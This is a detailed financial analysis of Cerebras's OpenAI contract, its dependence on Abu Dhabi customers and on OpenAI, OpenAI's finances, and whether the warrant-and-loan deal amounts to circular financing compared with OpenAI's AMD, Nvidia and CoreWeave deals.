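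Three contract manufacturers, Flex, Sanmina and Rocket EMS, assemble TSMC's finished wafers into machines. Barchart reports that they are increasing output more than tenfold through 2026. Because output is growing during the year, most of the machines will be finished in its later months, which is another reason to expect a rush of deliveries before the deadline. Finishing them late also leaves less time to fix any fault that appears only after the machines are running.

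### What a missed date would cost

If 50 megawatts started three months late, Cerebras would lose $100 million in revenue, at $8 million per megawatt a year. It could not make up the loss later, because the late segment still ends on its original date once any grace period has passed. If the building was ready but the machines weren't, Cerebras would also pay $22.5 million in rent, at $150 per kilowatt a month. If the building was late instead, Cerebras would have idle machines, with newer models on the way.

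A three-month delay to the whole first batch would cost Cerebras $420 million to $560 million in revenue. Nearly all of that loss would fall in 2027, when Cerebras plans to more than triple its revenue to at least $2.9 billion, and would equal 14% to 19% of that minimum. The first 250 megawatts could supply well over half of the 2027 target if they ran all year, so the plan depends heavily on what Cerebras delivers in the last weeks of 2026.

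The loan would not make a short delay much worse. Repayment begins only when the first 250 megawatts are complete, so a delay postpones it. Interest continues to accrue at about $5 million a month on the full balance, but Cerebras can still avoid it by repaying in computing later.

A long delay makes the contract's harsher remedies available. If OpenAI used its right to end the whole contract, it could demand immediate repayment of the $1 billion, with interest on whatever Cerebras repaid in cash.

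## Dependence on a few customers

Customer concentration is the degree to which a company's sales depend on a few buyers. A dominant buyer can take away most of the seller's revenue by going elsewhere, which gives it bargaining power. US accounting rules therefore require companies to disclose every customer that provides at least 10% of revenue. G42 provided 85% of Cerebras's revenue in 2024, according to the prospectus.

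### Revenue, unpaid bills and backlog

When Cerebras went public, customers in Abu Dhabi dominated its past revenue and its receivables (bills customers hadn't yet paid), while OpenAI dominated its backlog of future orders.

In 2025, G42's share of Cerebras's revenue fell to 24%, but the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI accounted for 62%. Cerebras describes the two as related parties, which usually means that one controls or strongly influences the other, or that someone else controls both. They are therefore closer to a single customer that provided 86% of revenue, or about $439 million. All other customers together provided about $71 million. Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO* describes them as a fragmented group of smaller businesses, government bodies and cloud users.

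Cerebras's report for the first quarter of 2026 lists its largest customers without naming them (Cerebras, 2026). Customer A provided 63% of revenue and Customer B 11%, and the two are related parties. Customer A is almost certainly MBZUAI, because Customer A owed 78% of receivables at the end of 2025 and the prospectus gives MBZUAI's share on that date as 77.9%. Customer B is then almost certainly G42. OpenAI provided $16.9 million, or 9% of revenue, which was slightly too little for it to be listed.

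Cerebras's sales by region understate its reliance on Abu Dhabi. It billed 64% of first-quarter revenue to Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 36%, or $70 million, to the United States. Customer A accounts for nearly all of the 64%, so most of Customer B's $21 million must have been billed to the United States.

OpenAI's share grew quickly as Cerebras delivered more capacity. It reached 34% in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras* (Prior, 2026). That is about $72 million, which suggests OpenAI had only 25 to 45 megawatts in use on average.

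| | MBZUAI and G42 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | 86% | none |
| Unpaid bills, end of 2025 | at least 78% | under 10% |
| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | 74% | 9% |
| Unpaid bills, end of March 2026 | 54% | not disclosed |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | not disclosed | 34% |
| Backlog, end of March 2026 | at most about a fifth | about four-fifths or more |

If a customer defaults on its bills, Cerebras loses money on work it has already done. At the end of March, an unnamed Customer C owed 32% of the unpaid total, although it provided less than 10% of the quarter's revenue. Customer C seems unlikely to be OpenAI. By then Cerebras had offset $21.6 million of OpenAI's bills against the loan, more than the revenue it had recognised from OpenAI, so OpenAI shouldn't have owed much.

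Cerebras still owed OpenAI $982.9 million at the end of March. It classed $621.3 million of that as due within a year, well ahead of the contract's repayment schedule, and said it expected to keep repaying with services. OpenAI has therefore paid in advance for much of its early capacity, and Cerebras faces the risk of unpaid bills only once the loan has been paid down.

Cerebras's backlog was $25.0 billion at the end of March, and OpenAI's contract is worth more than $20 billion. These figures suggest that OpenAI accounts for at least four-fifths of the backlog. Its share could be somewhat lower if the contract value includes data-centre costs for the later batches, because Cerebras counts those costs in the backlog only for the first 250 megawatts. Cerebras expected to recognise 16% of the backlog as revenue by March 2028 and another 45% in the following two years, leaving 39%, almost $10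 billion, for after March 2030. Cerebras therefore needs OpenAI to stay solvent for a long time.

A backlog exaggerates the importance of customers with long contracts. A university that orders machines in April and receives them in May may never appear in a quarter-end backlog, however much it spends. Cerebras also excludes large cloud companies such as Amazon from its backlog, according to Zhitong Finance's account of the August earnings call. Amazon's order therefore can't explain why the backlog grew in the first half of 2026, even though the order includes a binding lease.

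### A new dominant customer

Analysts differed in April on whether the new contracts would make Cerebras less dependent on a few customers. Tom's Hardware expected the OpenAI and Amazon agreements to diversify its revenue, while TechInsights' *Cerebras S-1, Episode Two* (2026) listed customer concentration among the risks that "remain unaddressed". The first view fits 2026, when purchases from Abu Dhabi and OpenAI overlapped, but the second better describes the period after that.

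Customers other than OpenAI brought in about $139 million in the third quarter, or $557 million at an annual rate. With all 750 megawatts running, OpenAI would pay $5.0 billion to $6.7 billion a year. To supply half of Cerebras's revenue, the other customers would have to spend nine to twelve times as much as they did in the third quarter. Cerebras's revenue may therefore be most evenly divided in late 2026, unless its newer customers' spending grows very fast.

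Cerebras's dependence has mostly shifted from G42 and MBZUAI, both in Abu Dhabi, to OpenAI, which changes the risk. The Abu Dhabi customers mainly bought machines in large projects, and Cerebras could not count on more projects to follow. Their location also caused political trouble, including the security review that delayed the first public offering. OpenAI has made a multi-year take-or-pay commitment, so Cerebras can plan its revenue much further ahead.

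Cerebras also has to commit to spending much further ahead, which makes losing a customer more dangerous. By June 2026 it had signed data-centre leases worth about $3.9 billion that had not yet begun, on top of $460 million owed on leases already running. If a customer in Abu Dhabi had stopped ordering in 2025, Cerebras would have lost sales but could have stopped building machines, whereas if OpenAI stopped paying in 2028, Cerebras would still have to pay rent on the data centres.

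### The ban on serving OpenAI's competitors

Cerebras agreed in its contract with OpenAI not to serve certain named competitors of OpenAI, which probably include Anthropic, Google and Meta. The restriction makes it harder for Cerebras to become less dependent on its largest customers, because few organisations need hundreds of megawatts of fast inference. Most that do are cloud companies or developers of leading AI models, and the developers compete directly with OpenAI.

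Anthropic would be the most expensive customer to lose. Its users have shown they will pay several times the standard price for a faster model, as SemiAnalysis did with Claude. Anthropic has also overtaken OpenAI in revenue, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in the Korean news article *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026).

OpenAI would want such a clause because any speed advantage that Cerebras chips give its coding tools would disappear once a rival could rent the same chips. The ban also protects OpenAI's supply, since Cerebras could otherwise offer scarce machines to the highest bidder.

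For now, Cerebras probably loses little business to the ban. It has struggled to find enough data-centre space for its existing customers, and OpenAI is due to take most of the space it has secured up to the end of 2027. The loss should grow from 2029, when OpenAI's first terms end and Cerebras will need buyers for whatever OpenAI doesn't renew. If OpenAI left altogether, the ban would presumably end with the contract, but Cerebras would only then be able to start selling to customers it could have been serving for years.

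The ban does not cover every company that sells AI models. Cerebras signed with Amazon, which develops its own models, three months after signing with OpenAI. Amazon also sells access to Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock, its service for renting models from many developers. Whether Amazon may run Claude on Cerebras machines depends on how the clause treats a competitor's model in another company's data centre. The answer could considerably affect the size of Amazon's orders.

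### The agreement with Amazon

Cerebras's deal with Amazon does the most to reduce its dependence on OpenAI. The companies' March term sheet had become a definitive agreement by June, according to MarketBeat's *Cerebras Systems Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Amazon will install Cerebras machines in its own data centres and sell their output to its cloud customers. Zhitong Finance reports that the service will launch on Bedrock in the first quarter of 2027.

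Amazon and Cerebras plan to divide the work of answering a prompt. A model first reads the whole prompt, a step called prefill, which takes a lot of arithmetic but reuses each weight for many tokens at once. Amazon's Trainium 3 chips will handle prefill and Cerebras's CS-3 machines will generate the answer, according to The Energy Mag. Each Cerebras wafer should be able to serve more users because it will be used only for generation, the step it does best.

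Amazon could diversify Cerebras's revenue more than a second AI developer of the same size, because Amazon's cloud customers work in many industries and do not all cut spending at once. Cerebras also doesn't have to find buildings for the machines Amazon uses.

But neither company has published the value of the deal, and Cerebras had not recorded much revenue from it by autumn. Amazon also competes with Cerebras. Prior notes that Amazon unveiled its own inference chip, Trainium3SR, on 1 December, the same day Cerebras announced its partnership with Nvidia. If Amazon's chips become fast enough at generating answers, Amazon will have little reason to keep paying Cerebras.

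In June Cerebras gave Amazon a warrant to buy 2,696,678 shares at $100 each, expiring in June 2033. A tenth vested immediately, and the rest vests in stages if Amazon's payments to Cerebras reach certain levels within five years. The warrant therefore gives Amazon a reason to spend more, but a much weaker one than OpenAI has. Amazon would gain about $14 million by exercising the whole warrant at the 4 December closing price of $105.36, or $229 million at the offer price of $185.

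The effect on Cerebras's accounts may be far larger than either figure. At the end of June, about $50 million of its customer warrant asset was tied to neither OpenAI nor G42. This amount probably represents the Cerebras shares that had vested under Amazon's warrant, at about $185 a share. The warrant was barely worth exercising in December, but if the remaining shares carry the same value, Cerebras will eventually deduct about $500 million from its reported revenue for it.

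### G42's two warrants

G42's two warrants, from December 2025 and April 2026, had no conditions, so all 3.5 million shares vested immediately. G42 had exercised both by the end of April. If it has kept the shares, they give it about 1.5% of Cerebras.

Cerebras valued the December shares at $82.02 each and the April shares at $90.23, for a total of about $302 million. It expects to deduct this amount from revenue as it records the related sales, possibly until October 2031. Cerebras evidently expects to keep selling to Abu Dhabi for several more years, which would help offset OpenAI's growing share of sales. But G42 already has its shares and would lose nothing under the warrants by buying less.

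### Whether OpenAI needs Cerebras

OpenAI's products are the best evidence of how much it values Cerebras chips. GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model released in February 2026, needed their speed because OpenAI designed it for programmers to use interactively. At 1,000 tokens a second, the model can write a 500-token function in half a second, compared with five seconds for an ordinary service running at 100 tokens a second.

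Spark was a specialised model offered as a preview. The August launch was more important because Ultrafast mode ran GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most capable model, on Cerebras machines. It showed that Cerebras could serve a leading model despite each wafer's small memory, at least to customers willing to pay for speed.

Six weeks later, OpenAI introduced an Ultrafast mode for GPT-6.1 Sol that ran on Nvidia GPUs. *Cerebras涨超10%，Altman称其是OpenAI的“密切合作伙伴”*, a Chinese financial news article by 杨, reports that Cerebras shares fell 20% in a week to their lowest level since the public offering. Investors feared that OpenAI was moving its most important inference work to Nvidia. That Friday, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly called Cerebras a close partner and said the two companies were still working together on speed. The shares rose more than 10% at one point the following Monday.

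Altman gave a friendly reply but did not explain why OpenAI had chosen Nvidia. Analysts at Citi thought it was too early to read much into the choice. They expected leading developers to launch their newest models on internal chips and later move them to outside hardware or Cerebras's cloud. They left their forecasts of Cerebras's revenue up to 2028 unchanged, but were more worried about its gross margin and warned that any further fall could hurt confidence in a highly valued stock.

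Citi's explanation is plausible because adapting a model to Cerebras takes work. Engineers have to split it across many wafers, and a new model may be larger or structured differently from the last. Most developers already use GPUs, so launching on them is quicker.

A shortage of machines could also explain it. The 25 to 45 megawatts that OpenAI seems to have had in the third quarter could run at most 1,000 to 1,800 wafers. A model the size of DeepSeek V4 needs at least nineteen wafers for its weights alone, so even 1,800 wafers would hold fewer than a hundred copies. If GPT-6.1 Sol is similar in size or larger, OpenAI may not have had enough wafers to launch it while still serving GPT-5.6 Sol.

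The more worrying possibility for Cerebras is that OpenAI got enough speed from GPUs and saw no reason to pay for more. If so, Cerebras would have to stay clearly faster than each new Nvidia product to keep OpenAI's business, because users buy Ultrafast mode for its speed and have no particular reason to care which chip runs it.

The companies' other plans suggest that their partnership will continue. Cerebras's founders wrote in the prospectus that the companies had agreed to design future models and Cerebras hardware together. A model built around the wafer's memory would be harder to move to GPUs. In the same week as the Nvidia episode, another article in 杨's publication reported that OpenAI was considering a $500 "Pro Max" subscription that would include its fastest services, possibly running on Cerebras hardware.

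Nvidia's December partnership with Cerebras also gives customers less need to choose between the two companies' chips. It splits each request between Nvidia and Cerebras machines, much as in the Amazon arrangement, and Nvidia's Dynamo software coordinates them. Prior suggests that Nvidia would accept half of an AI agent's workload rather than lose all of it. If OpenAI adopted such a system, it could run the same model on both its many GPUs and its Cerebras capacity.

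On the evidence so far, OpenAI could replace Cerebras for most purposes, though some of its products would be slower or more expensive to run. Under the take-or-pay terms, it would still owe its fees for delivered capacity even if it ran Ultrafast mode on other chips. The effect of switching would appear when OpenAI decides whether to renew the first three-year terms and whether to order the additional 1.25 gigawatts, both of which it can decline.

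### Whether OpenAI can pay

A firm contract protects Cerebras only if OpenAI can pay. The Wall Street Journal reported on 3 December 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November. This was roughly the same as at the end of September and nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal target, which implies a target of a little over $60 billion.

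OpenAI has also committed about $750 billion to computing through the end of the decade, according to 박's summary of the report. Spread evenly over 2027 to 2030, that is about $188 billion a year, almost four times its annualised revenue. OpenAI is private and doesn't publish accounts, so it isn't clear how large its losses are, but the Journal described them as much larger than Anthropic's.

OpenAI says it had more than $130 billion in cash at the end of September. It was also preparing for a possible stock market listing in 2027 and trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, both lower than it had earlier planned (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles*). The valuation under discussion in September was $1.4 trillion. The $20 billion would pay for less than six weeks of computing at the average rate.

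The cash, the new funding and four years of revenue at the current level add up to $350 billion, which leaves the computing commitments $400 billion short. If revenue instead grew by 50% a year, it would total about $610 billion over the four years, and with the cash and new funding OpenAI could just cover its commitments. It would still have nothing left for salaries or other expenses. (The real schedule may be less demanding, since some of the $750 billion may fall due before 2027 and some suppliers may accept delays.)

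OpenAI must grow by about 50% a year, raise several hundred billion dollars more, or reduce its commitments. That growth rate is not an absurd assumption, since OpenAI grew quickly until recently.

Cerebras's $20 billion contract is less than 3% of OpenAI's computing commitments, and OpenAI has enough cash to pay for it six times over. The fees would take about 4% of OpenAI's present revenue once the first 250 megawatts are running, and 10% to 13% once all 750 are.

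OpenAI would therefore save little by defaulting on Cerebras, and it would lose fast computing that some of its products use. It could save much more by defaulting on its larger suppliers. But a company in serious financial trouble usually tries to renegotiate with all its suppliers, and Cerebras has far more to lose from a dispute than OpenAI does.

OpenAI might ask for later deliveries before it considered breaking the contract. Cerebras warned that the timing of revenue from its backlog could change if a customer requested different delivery dates. If Cerebras agreed to postpone the second and third batches by a year each, $3.3 billion to $4.4 billion of revenue would move to later years. Cerebras would still have to pay for any buildings it had already leased for those batches.

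### The sell-off in December

Cerebras shares fell almost 18% on 4 December, the day after the Journal's report, to $105.36. That was 43% below the offer price and 73% below their peak of $386.34, reached on the first day of trading. Shares in Oracle, which also supplies OpenAI with computing, fell more than 9%. Cerebras shares still ended the week about 6% above their 30 November close, because the partnership with Nvidia had pushed them up earlier in the week.

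The worry about OpenAI's spending began with its sales. Growth had sped up in the third quarter and then almost stopped, according to the people who spoke to the Journal. They blamed a disappointing launch of GPT-6.2, after which both consumers and businesses spent less than OpenAI had expected. Investors had already had a similar shock on 8 October, when AI stocks fell sharply on a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was much lower than believed (Wheatley, 2026).

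OpenAI replied that it was at an early stage of realising the technology's economic potential. It pointed to its advertising business, which had reached $3 billion in annualised revenue, and to new opportunities in cybersecurity. Advertising is growing quickly but makes up only 6% of the total.

The published accounts of the Journal's report do not mention OpenAI cutting or delaying its order from Cerebras. The fall in the share price reflects a greater chance that OpenAI will need to do so, or that it won't renew its capacity and order more. According to Prior, the eleven analysts who follow Cerebras have an average price target of $210.18, about twice the closing price that Friday. Some of those targets probably predate the report.

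### Who else could use the capacity

Cerebras responds to doubts about OpenAI by saying that other buyers are waiting. "The demand for fast inference is enormous," Feldman said in Cerebras's August results. He has a seller's interest in saying so, but Cerebras had also been so short of machines that it rented some of its own back from a customer. If OpenAI gave up a few dozen megawatts during such a shortage, Cerebras could probably find another user for them.

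Replacing all 750 megawatts would be much harder, and how hard would depend on why OpenAI had stopped paying. If people and businesses were spending less on all AI, Cerebras's other customers would be cutting back too. If they were only leaving OpenAI for Anthropic or Google, there would still be plenty of demand for fast chips, but Cerebras might be unable to serve those companies while the ban remained in force.

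Cerebras has been adding large customers. Feldman told CNBC that revenue from the Microsoft agreement could begin in the first quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026). Amazon's service is due to open in the same quarter. In its August results, Cerebras named the chipmaker AMD and the security company CrowdStrike among its customers and partners.

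Sacra also reports a plan from October to offer Cerebras computing through Oracle's cloud. Oracle would bring in customers that Cerebras doesn't reach on its own, but it offers less protection against trouble at OpenAI than Oracle's size suggests, because Oracle also depends on OpenAI. The rating agency S&P estimated earlier in 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about half of Oracle's backlog, which has since grown to $664 billion.

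## Whether this is circular financing

Circular financing is an arrangement in which companies that trade with each other also fund or own each other, so that money or value returns towards its source. Typically, according to Built In, one company funds another, which then spends the money on the first company's products. This is legal, but it makes sales harder to interpret. If a chipmaker's customer is spending the chipmaker's money, a large order is weak evidence that anyone else wants the chips.

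The deal resembles circular financing because OpenAI is Cerebras's customer, lender and shareholder at once. In typical circular financing, the seller funds the buyer, but here OpenAI, the buyer, funded Cerebras, the seller, and received shares.

### Circular financing and its near relations

Several arrangements resemble one another because money or shares pass between a buyer and a seller in addition to the ordinary payment.

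| Arrangement | What happens | Who loses if the buyer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor financing | The seller lends to the buyer or invests in it, and the buyer spends the money on the seller's products | The seller loses its loan or investment as well as future sales |
| Customer advance | The buyer pays or lends money before delivery | The seller loses future sales but has received some cash early |
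| Volume rebate paid in shares | The seller gives the buyer shares as it buys more | The seller loses future sales, and its shareholders don't get back the shares already given |
| Round-tripping | Two companies pass money back and forth so that they can report sales with no real purpose | Investors who relied on the reported sales |

Suppose a company sells $100 of computing. With vendor financing, it lends the buyer $100 and gets the same $100 back as payment. It reports $100 of revenue but has no new cash, only a claim on the buyer. The sale is still real if the buyer uses the computing and later repays the loan from its own earnings. With a customer advance, the buyer pays the $100 before the machines exist. With a rebate in shares, the buyer pays $100 and receives perhaps $9 of the seller's stock.

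In round-tripping, the seller might pay the buyer $100 for consulting it doesn't need, and the buyer would return the money by ordering computing it doesn't need either. Companies that do this to inflate their revenue are deceiving investors, and it can be fraud. Nothing disclosed about the Cerebras deal resembles round-tripping, since OpenAI runs products on Cerebras's machines.

In vendor financing and round-tripping, the seller's own cash comes back to it. A rebate in shares sends value back to the buyer instead, so it counts as circular financing only under a broad definition.

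### The cash and the shares, step by step

| When | From OpenAI to Cerebras | From Cerebras to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | A promise to buy 750 megawatts | A warrant for up to 33.4 million shares, none yet vested |
| January 2026 | A loan of $1.0 billion | The right to 4.5 million of the shares |
| From early 2026 | Payment for computing, at first by cancelling part of the loan | Computing |
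| June 2026 | Nothing further | The right to another 5.6 million shares |
| July 2026 | About $100 | 10.0 million shares |
| To the end of the contract | The rest of more than $20 billion | The rest of the computing, and more shares on delivery dates |

Cerebras gives OpenAI no cash in any of these steps. It may repay part of the loan in cash later, but that would only return OpenAI's own money. The deal therefore lacks the main feature of vendor financing.

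OpenAI could still sell its shares to outside investors and use the money to pay Cerebras. Under a registration rights agreement signed in December 2025, OpenAI can require Cerebras to register the warrant shares for resale. At the 4 December closing price of $105.36, OpenAI's 10.0 million shares were worth $1.06 billion. That would pay for roughly half a year of the first 250 megawatts, or about two months of the full 750.

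The timing of the shares is harder to defend than the direction of the cash. A rebate normally follows spending, but OpenAI received almost a third of the warrant before it had bought much. By the end of September 2026, Cerebras had earned at most about $220 million from OpenAI, assuming OpenAI accounted for all cloud revenue in the second quarter. OpenAI's shares in Cerebras were worth nearly five times that in December.

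The loan explains part of this. Its terms also look generous to OpenAI compared with what other investors got. In January and February 2026, private investors paid Cerebras $1.0 billion for 11.4 million preferred shares at $89.02 each. In January, OpenAI lent Cerebras the same amount and received the right to buy 4.5 million shares for almost nothing, and Cerebras still had to repay the loan. At the private investors' price, those shares were worth $397 million, or 40% of the loan. A healthy company would not pay such a fee just to borrow, so the shares make sense only as part of what Cerebras gave up to win the computing contract.

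### OpenAI's deals with AMD, Nvidia and CoreWeave

OpenAI has made other deals that combine computing with shares or financing. In the Nvidia deal the supplier funds the buyer.

| Supplier | Who provides funding or credit | Who receives shares | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | OpenAI lends to Cerebras | OpenAI | Customer advance and share rebate |
| AMD | Neither funds the other | OpenAI | Share rebate |
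| Nvidia | Nvidia invests in OpenAI | Nvidia | Vendor financing |
| CoreWeave | Nvidia supports CoreWeave with a guarantee | OpenAI | Share rebate, with vendor support behind it |

AMD's warrant is the closest parallel to Cerebras's. It lets OpenAI buy up to 160 million AMD shares, almost 10% of the company, for one cent each. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI gets no shares until it has deployed the first gigawatt of AMD chips. It gets the full number only if it buys everything in the agreement and AMD's share price reaches $600. At that price, the shares would be worth $96 billion. Tom's Hardware considers this more conservative than Nvidia's deals because AMD rewards OpenAI for buying its chips but doesn't pay for the purchases.

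In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it would invest $100 billion in OpenAI to help build data centres, paying in stages as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. Fortune (2025) described this as by far the largest of Nvidia's "circular" deals with customers. But in March 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that $100 billion was "not in the cards" and that a $30 billion investment might be Nvidia's last in OpenAI, according to BlockEden.xyz's *The Great AI Circular Financing Loop* (2026).

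By July Nvidia was considering a different kind of help. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) relayed reports that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion for an OpenAI data centre in southern Ohio and separately finance OpenAI's purchase of $350 billion of Nvidia chips. The guarantee would let the site's developer, an arm of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, borrow more cheaply than it could on OpenAI's credit alone.

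Nvidia has since disclosed a smaller guarantee in its filings. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts it at up to $105 billion for SB Energy's Ohio campus, which is evidently the same project. Nvidia pays only if a tenant becomes insolvent or fails to pay what it owes. The guarantee takes effect as leases begin and declines over 20 years. Nvidia may never pay anything, but the developer's lenders can rely on Nvidia's credit.

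SB Energy has also given OpenAI warrants worth an estimated $5.5 billion, according to The News International's *OpenAI receives $5.5B in SB Energy warrants ahead of SoftBank IPO* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI, owns part of OpenAI, and guarantees rent on a site whose developer has given OpenAI warrants. This arrangement is much closer to circular financing than the Cerebras deal is.

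CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips, has contracts with OpenAI totalling $22.4 billion, which AI CERTs calls "stock-for-capacity deals". Nvidia has promised to pay for some of CoreWeave's unused capacity until 2032, under an agreement initially worth $6.3 billion, so it may have to rent back its own chips if CoreWeave's customers rent less. Cerebras has announced no such protection from a supplier. Even with Nvidia's promise, CoreWeave's lenders have become more cautious. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that CoreWeave's newest loan facility cost one percentage point more.

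Cape Fear Advisors also found that in three recent share grants, the recipient gets its shares later in the deal. For example, a warrant at the cloud company Akamai vests on payment. If other suppliers follow, the early shares OpenAI got from Cerebras may come to look unusually favourable.

### The telecom comparison

Critics often compare these deals with the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when network equipment makers lent new phone and internet companies money to buy their equipment. In *Circular Financing*, Tunguz (2025) compared Nvidia's financing of its customers with that of Lucent, one of the largest of these lenders. Others cite Nortel, Lucent's Canadian rival.

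When their customers failed, the equipment makers lost both the money they had lent them and the orders they had expected next. A supplier that had lent a phone company $100 million and sold it $100 million of switches had already reported the sale as revenue, and it had to write off the loan when the phone company went bankrupt.

If OpenAI failed, Cerebras would lose OpenAI's future orders but would have no loan to write off, because Cerebras is the borrower. Nvidia, which has put money into OpenAI, is more like Lucent than Cerebras is.

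The telecom comparison works better for the amount of construction. According to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), the US Federal Reserve said in its November 2026 financial stability report that the pace of AI investment might soon exceed that of the 1990s telecom cycle. It also said that strong cash flows had limited the largest cloud companies' need to borrow, at least until 2026. Many telecom start-ups had no such income, and neither does Cerebras, which is still losing money on its operations.

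### The critics' argument

Critics of circular deals argue that when suppliers offer shares to buyers, they encourage them to order more than they need. In their view, the announced orders raise the suppliers' market value, which makes the buyers' shares worth more and helps them pay for further orders. Each company's worth then depends on the others, so one failure can spread to all of them.

Official institutions as well as commentators have made versions of this argument. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), a blog post for the International Monetary Fund, reported on 14 circular transactions since 2023. In these, companies had provided about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments, or about 68 cents of funding for each dollar of promised revenue.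 OpenAI's loan to Cerebras was about five cents for each dollar of its order, and it went from the buyer to the seller.

OpenAI has been at the centre of these concerns since 2025. UBS's *Should recent AI financing deals be a cause for concern?* described investors wondering whether OpenAI was in the middle of a web of vendor financing. The American Prospect (2025), a political magazine, compared OpenAI to Atlas, holding up the whole AI sector on "vague IOUs about the future".

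### Whether the shares encourage excess orders

The Cerebras warrant is too small for OpenAI to profit by ordering computing it doesn't need. If the shares vest in proportion to capacity, OpenAI will have received 18.8 million after spending about $20 billion. Each share would have to be worth about $1,060 to cover that spending, and the highest price so far is $386.34.

OpenAI also left 1.25 of the deal's 2 gigawatts optional. Committing to all 2 gigawatts would have given it a stronger claim to the full warrant, so it would have had reason to commit to more at the start if the shares were driving the size of the order.

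The shares could still have affected which supplier OpenAI chose. At the 30 November share price, they amounted to a discount of 5% to 17%, which is enough to sway a buyer choosing between two similar offers. That is ordinary competition, and a cash price cut would have had the same effect.

The early shares are a better example of what critics have in mind, because OpenAI earned them by signing the deal and lending Cerebras $1 billion. In May 2026 The Information's *OpenAI Is Making Billions Just by Promising to Buy From Suppliers* estimated that OpenAI's gain from Cerebras could eventually exceed $5 billion. Apart from the loan, "just by promising" is a fair description of how OpenAI got the shares it had by July, but it is an exaggeration for most of the warrant, since 70% of it depends on delivery dates.

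It is harder to dismiss a weaker version of the critics' claim, that outsiders can't tell how much computing OpenAI would have bought from Cerebras without the warrant. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says circular financing is "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". OpenAI's fast services show that it wants some of Cerebras's computing, but they were running on perhaps 25 to 45 megawatts in the third quarter of 2026, a small part of the 750 it has ordered.

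### Whether the order raised Cerebras's value

The prices in Cerebras's prospectus strongly support this step. Investors paid $36.23 a share in September and October 2025. In December, Cerebras bought shares back from employees at the same price. In January and February, after it signed the OpenAI contract, new investors paid $89.02, almost two and a half times as much.

Some of that increase may have come from enthusiasm for AI in general, but probably nothing else at Cerebras changed as much in those months. Its share price has also fallen sharply on bad news about the relationship. It lost 20% in a week when OpenAI chose Nvidia chips for a fast service, as 杨 reported, and almost 18% on 4 December, after reports of weak sales at OpenAI.

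It is normal for a supplier to become more valuable when it wins a contract worth forty times its annual revenue. The share price would be misleading if investors took the order as proof of demand without allowing for the shares Cerebras gave away to get it. Investors could allow for those shares from April 2026, when Cerebras disclosed the warrant. Those who bought privately in January probably knew about it too, since investors putting in hundreds of millions of dollars normally see a company's main contracts.

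### The shares that vested on market value

The 5.6 million shares that vested in June are the hardest to describe as a rebate. OpenAI almost certainly received them because Cerebras's market value had passed $40 billion, which didn't require OpenAI to buy any computing. OpenAI's own order had helped raise that value, so the shares were in effect a bonus for the stock market's reaction to its promise. They were still worth $587 million on 4 December.

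The shares can be defended as a rebate on the grounds that OpenAI's payments would eventually have earned them, but only if OpenAI goes on to make those payments. If it stops buying before it has paid enough, it will have shares that its purchases would never have earned.

To earn the last shares under the AMD warrant, OpenAI has to make its purchases and AMD's share price has to reach $600. The market value condition at Cerebras made the shares easier to earn because it was an alternative to payment, not an additional requirement.

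Other shareholders may have accepted the condition because they would be much richer if OpenAI met it. The target was almost five times Cerebras's valuation that autumn, and giving up about 2% of the company after such a rise would have seemed a small loss.

The condition also gave OpenAI a strong interest in Cerebras's share price during its first weeks of trading. In a video promoting the public offering, Sam Altman called Cerebras's chips "the best high-speed inference offering in the world right now", according to The Information. He may well believe it, given how much OpenAI has ordered. Cerebras described the $40 billion condition in its prospectus, so investors who read the description could discount his endorsement.

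These shares make up a sixth of the warrant. They are more like a success fee than a rebate, even though Cerebras records their value as a price cut.

### Whether the gains pay for more orders

OpenAI's Cerebras shares are worth too little to fund much. Their value on 4 December was about 0.14% of the roughly $750 billion that OpenAI has committed to computing. The published reports don't mention OpenAI selling or borrowing against any of them.

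OpenAI's combined gains from its suppliers could be more significant. AMD's warrant would be worth $96 billion if AMD's share price reached $600 and OpenAI bought everything in the agreement. Adding the estimated $5.5 billion for SB Energy and $5 billion for Cerebras would bring the total to almost $107 billion, or about a seventh of OpenAI's computing commitments. OpenAI could then pay for a meaningful part of its computing with money from people who buy shares in its suppliers. But nine-tenths of the total depends on AMD, and OpenAI would first have to buy an enormous amount of computing.

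The higher share price has helped Cerebras more than OpenAI. Cerebras issued 11.4 million shares to raise $1.0 billion from private investors in early 2026. At the previous autumn's price, it would have had to issue 28.0 million. The difference of 16.6 million exceeds the 10.0 million shares OpenAI had received by July, so if the contract caused most of the price increase, it had already spared existing shareholders more dilution than OpenAI's shares caused.

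Cerebras then raised another $6.38 billion in its public offering, partly to build the capacity OpenAI had ordered. OpenAI's order therefore helped Cerebras raise the money it needed to fill that order. Many companies finance growth this way, and it works as long as the customer pays.

### How a failure would spread

A failure at OpenAI would hit Cerebras very hard, because OpenAI accounts for about four-fifths or more of Cerebras's backlog. A failure at Cerebras would do much less damage to OpenAI, which might lose its shares and the unpaid part of its loan to Cerebras. Together these are worth at most about $2 billion, less than 2% of the cash OpenAI reported at the end of September. OpenAI would also lose some fast computing that it would have trouble replacing quickly. Axios warned that in circular deals, if one company has a problem, "both of us have a problem", but here that risk falls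 mainly on Cerebras.

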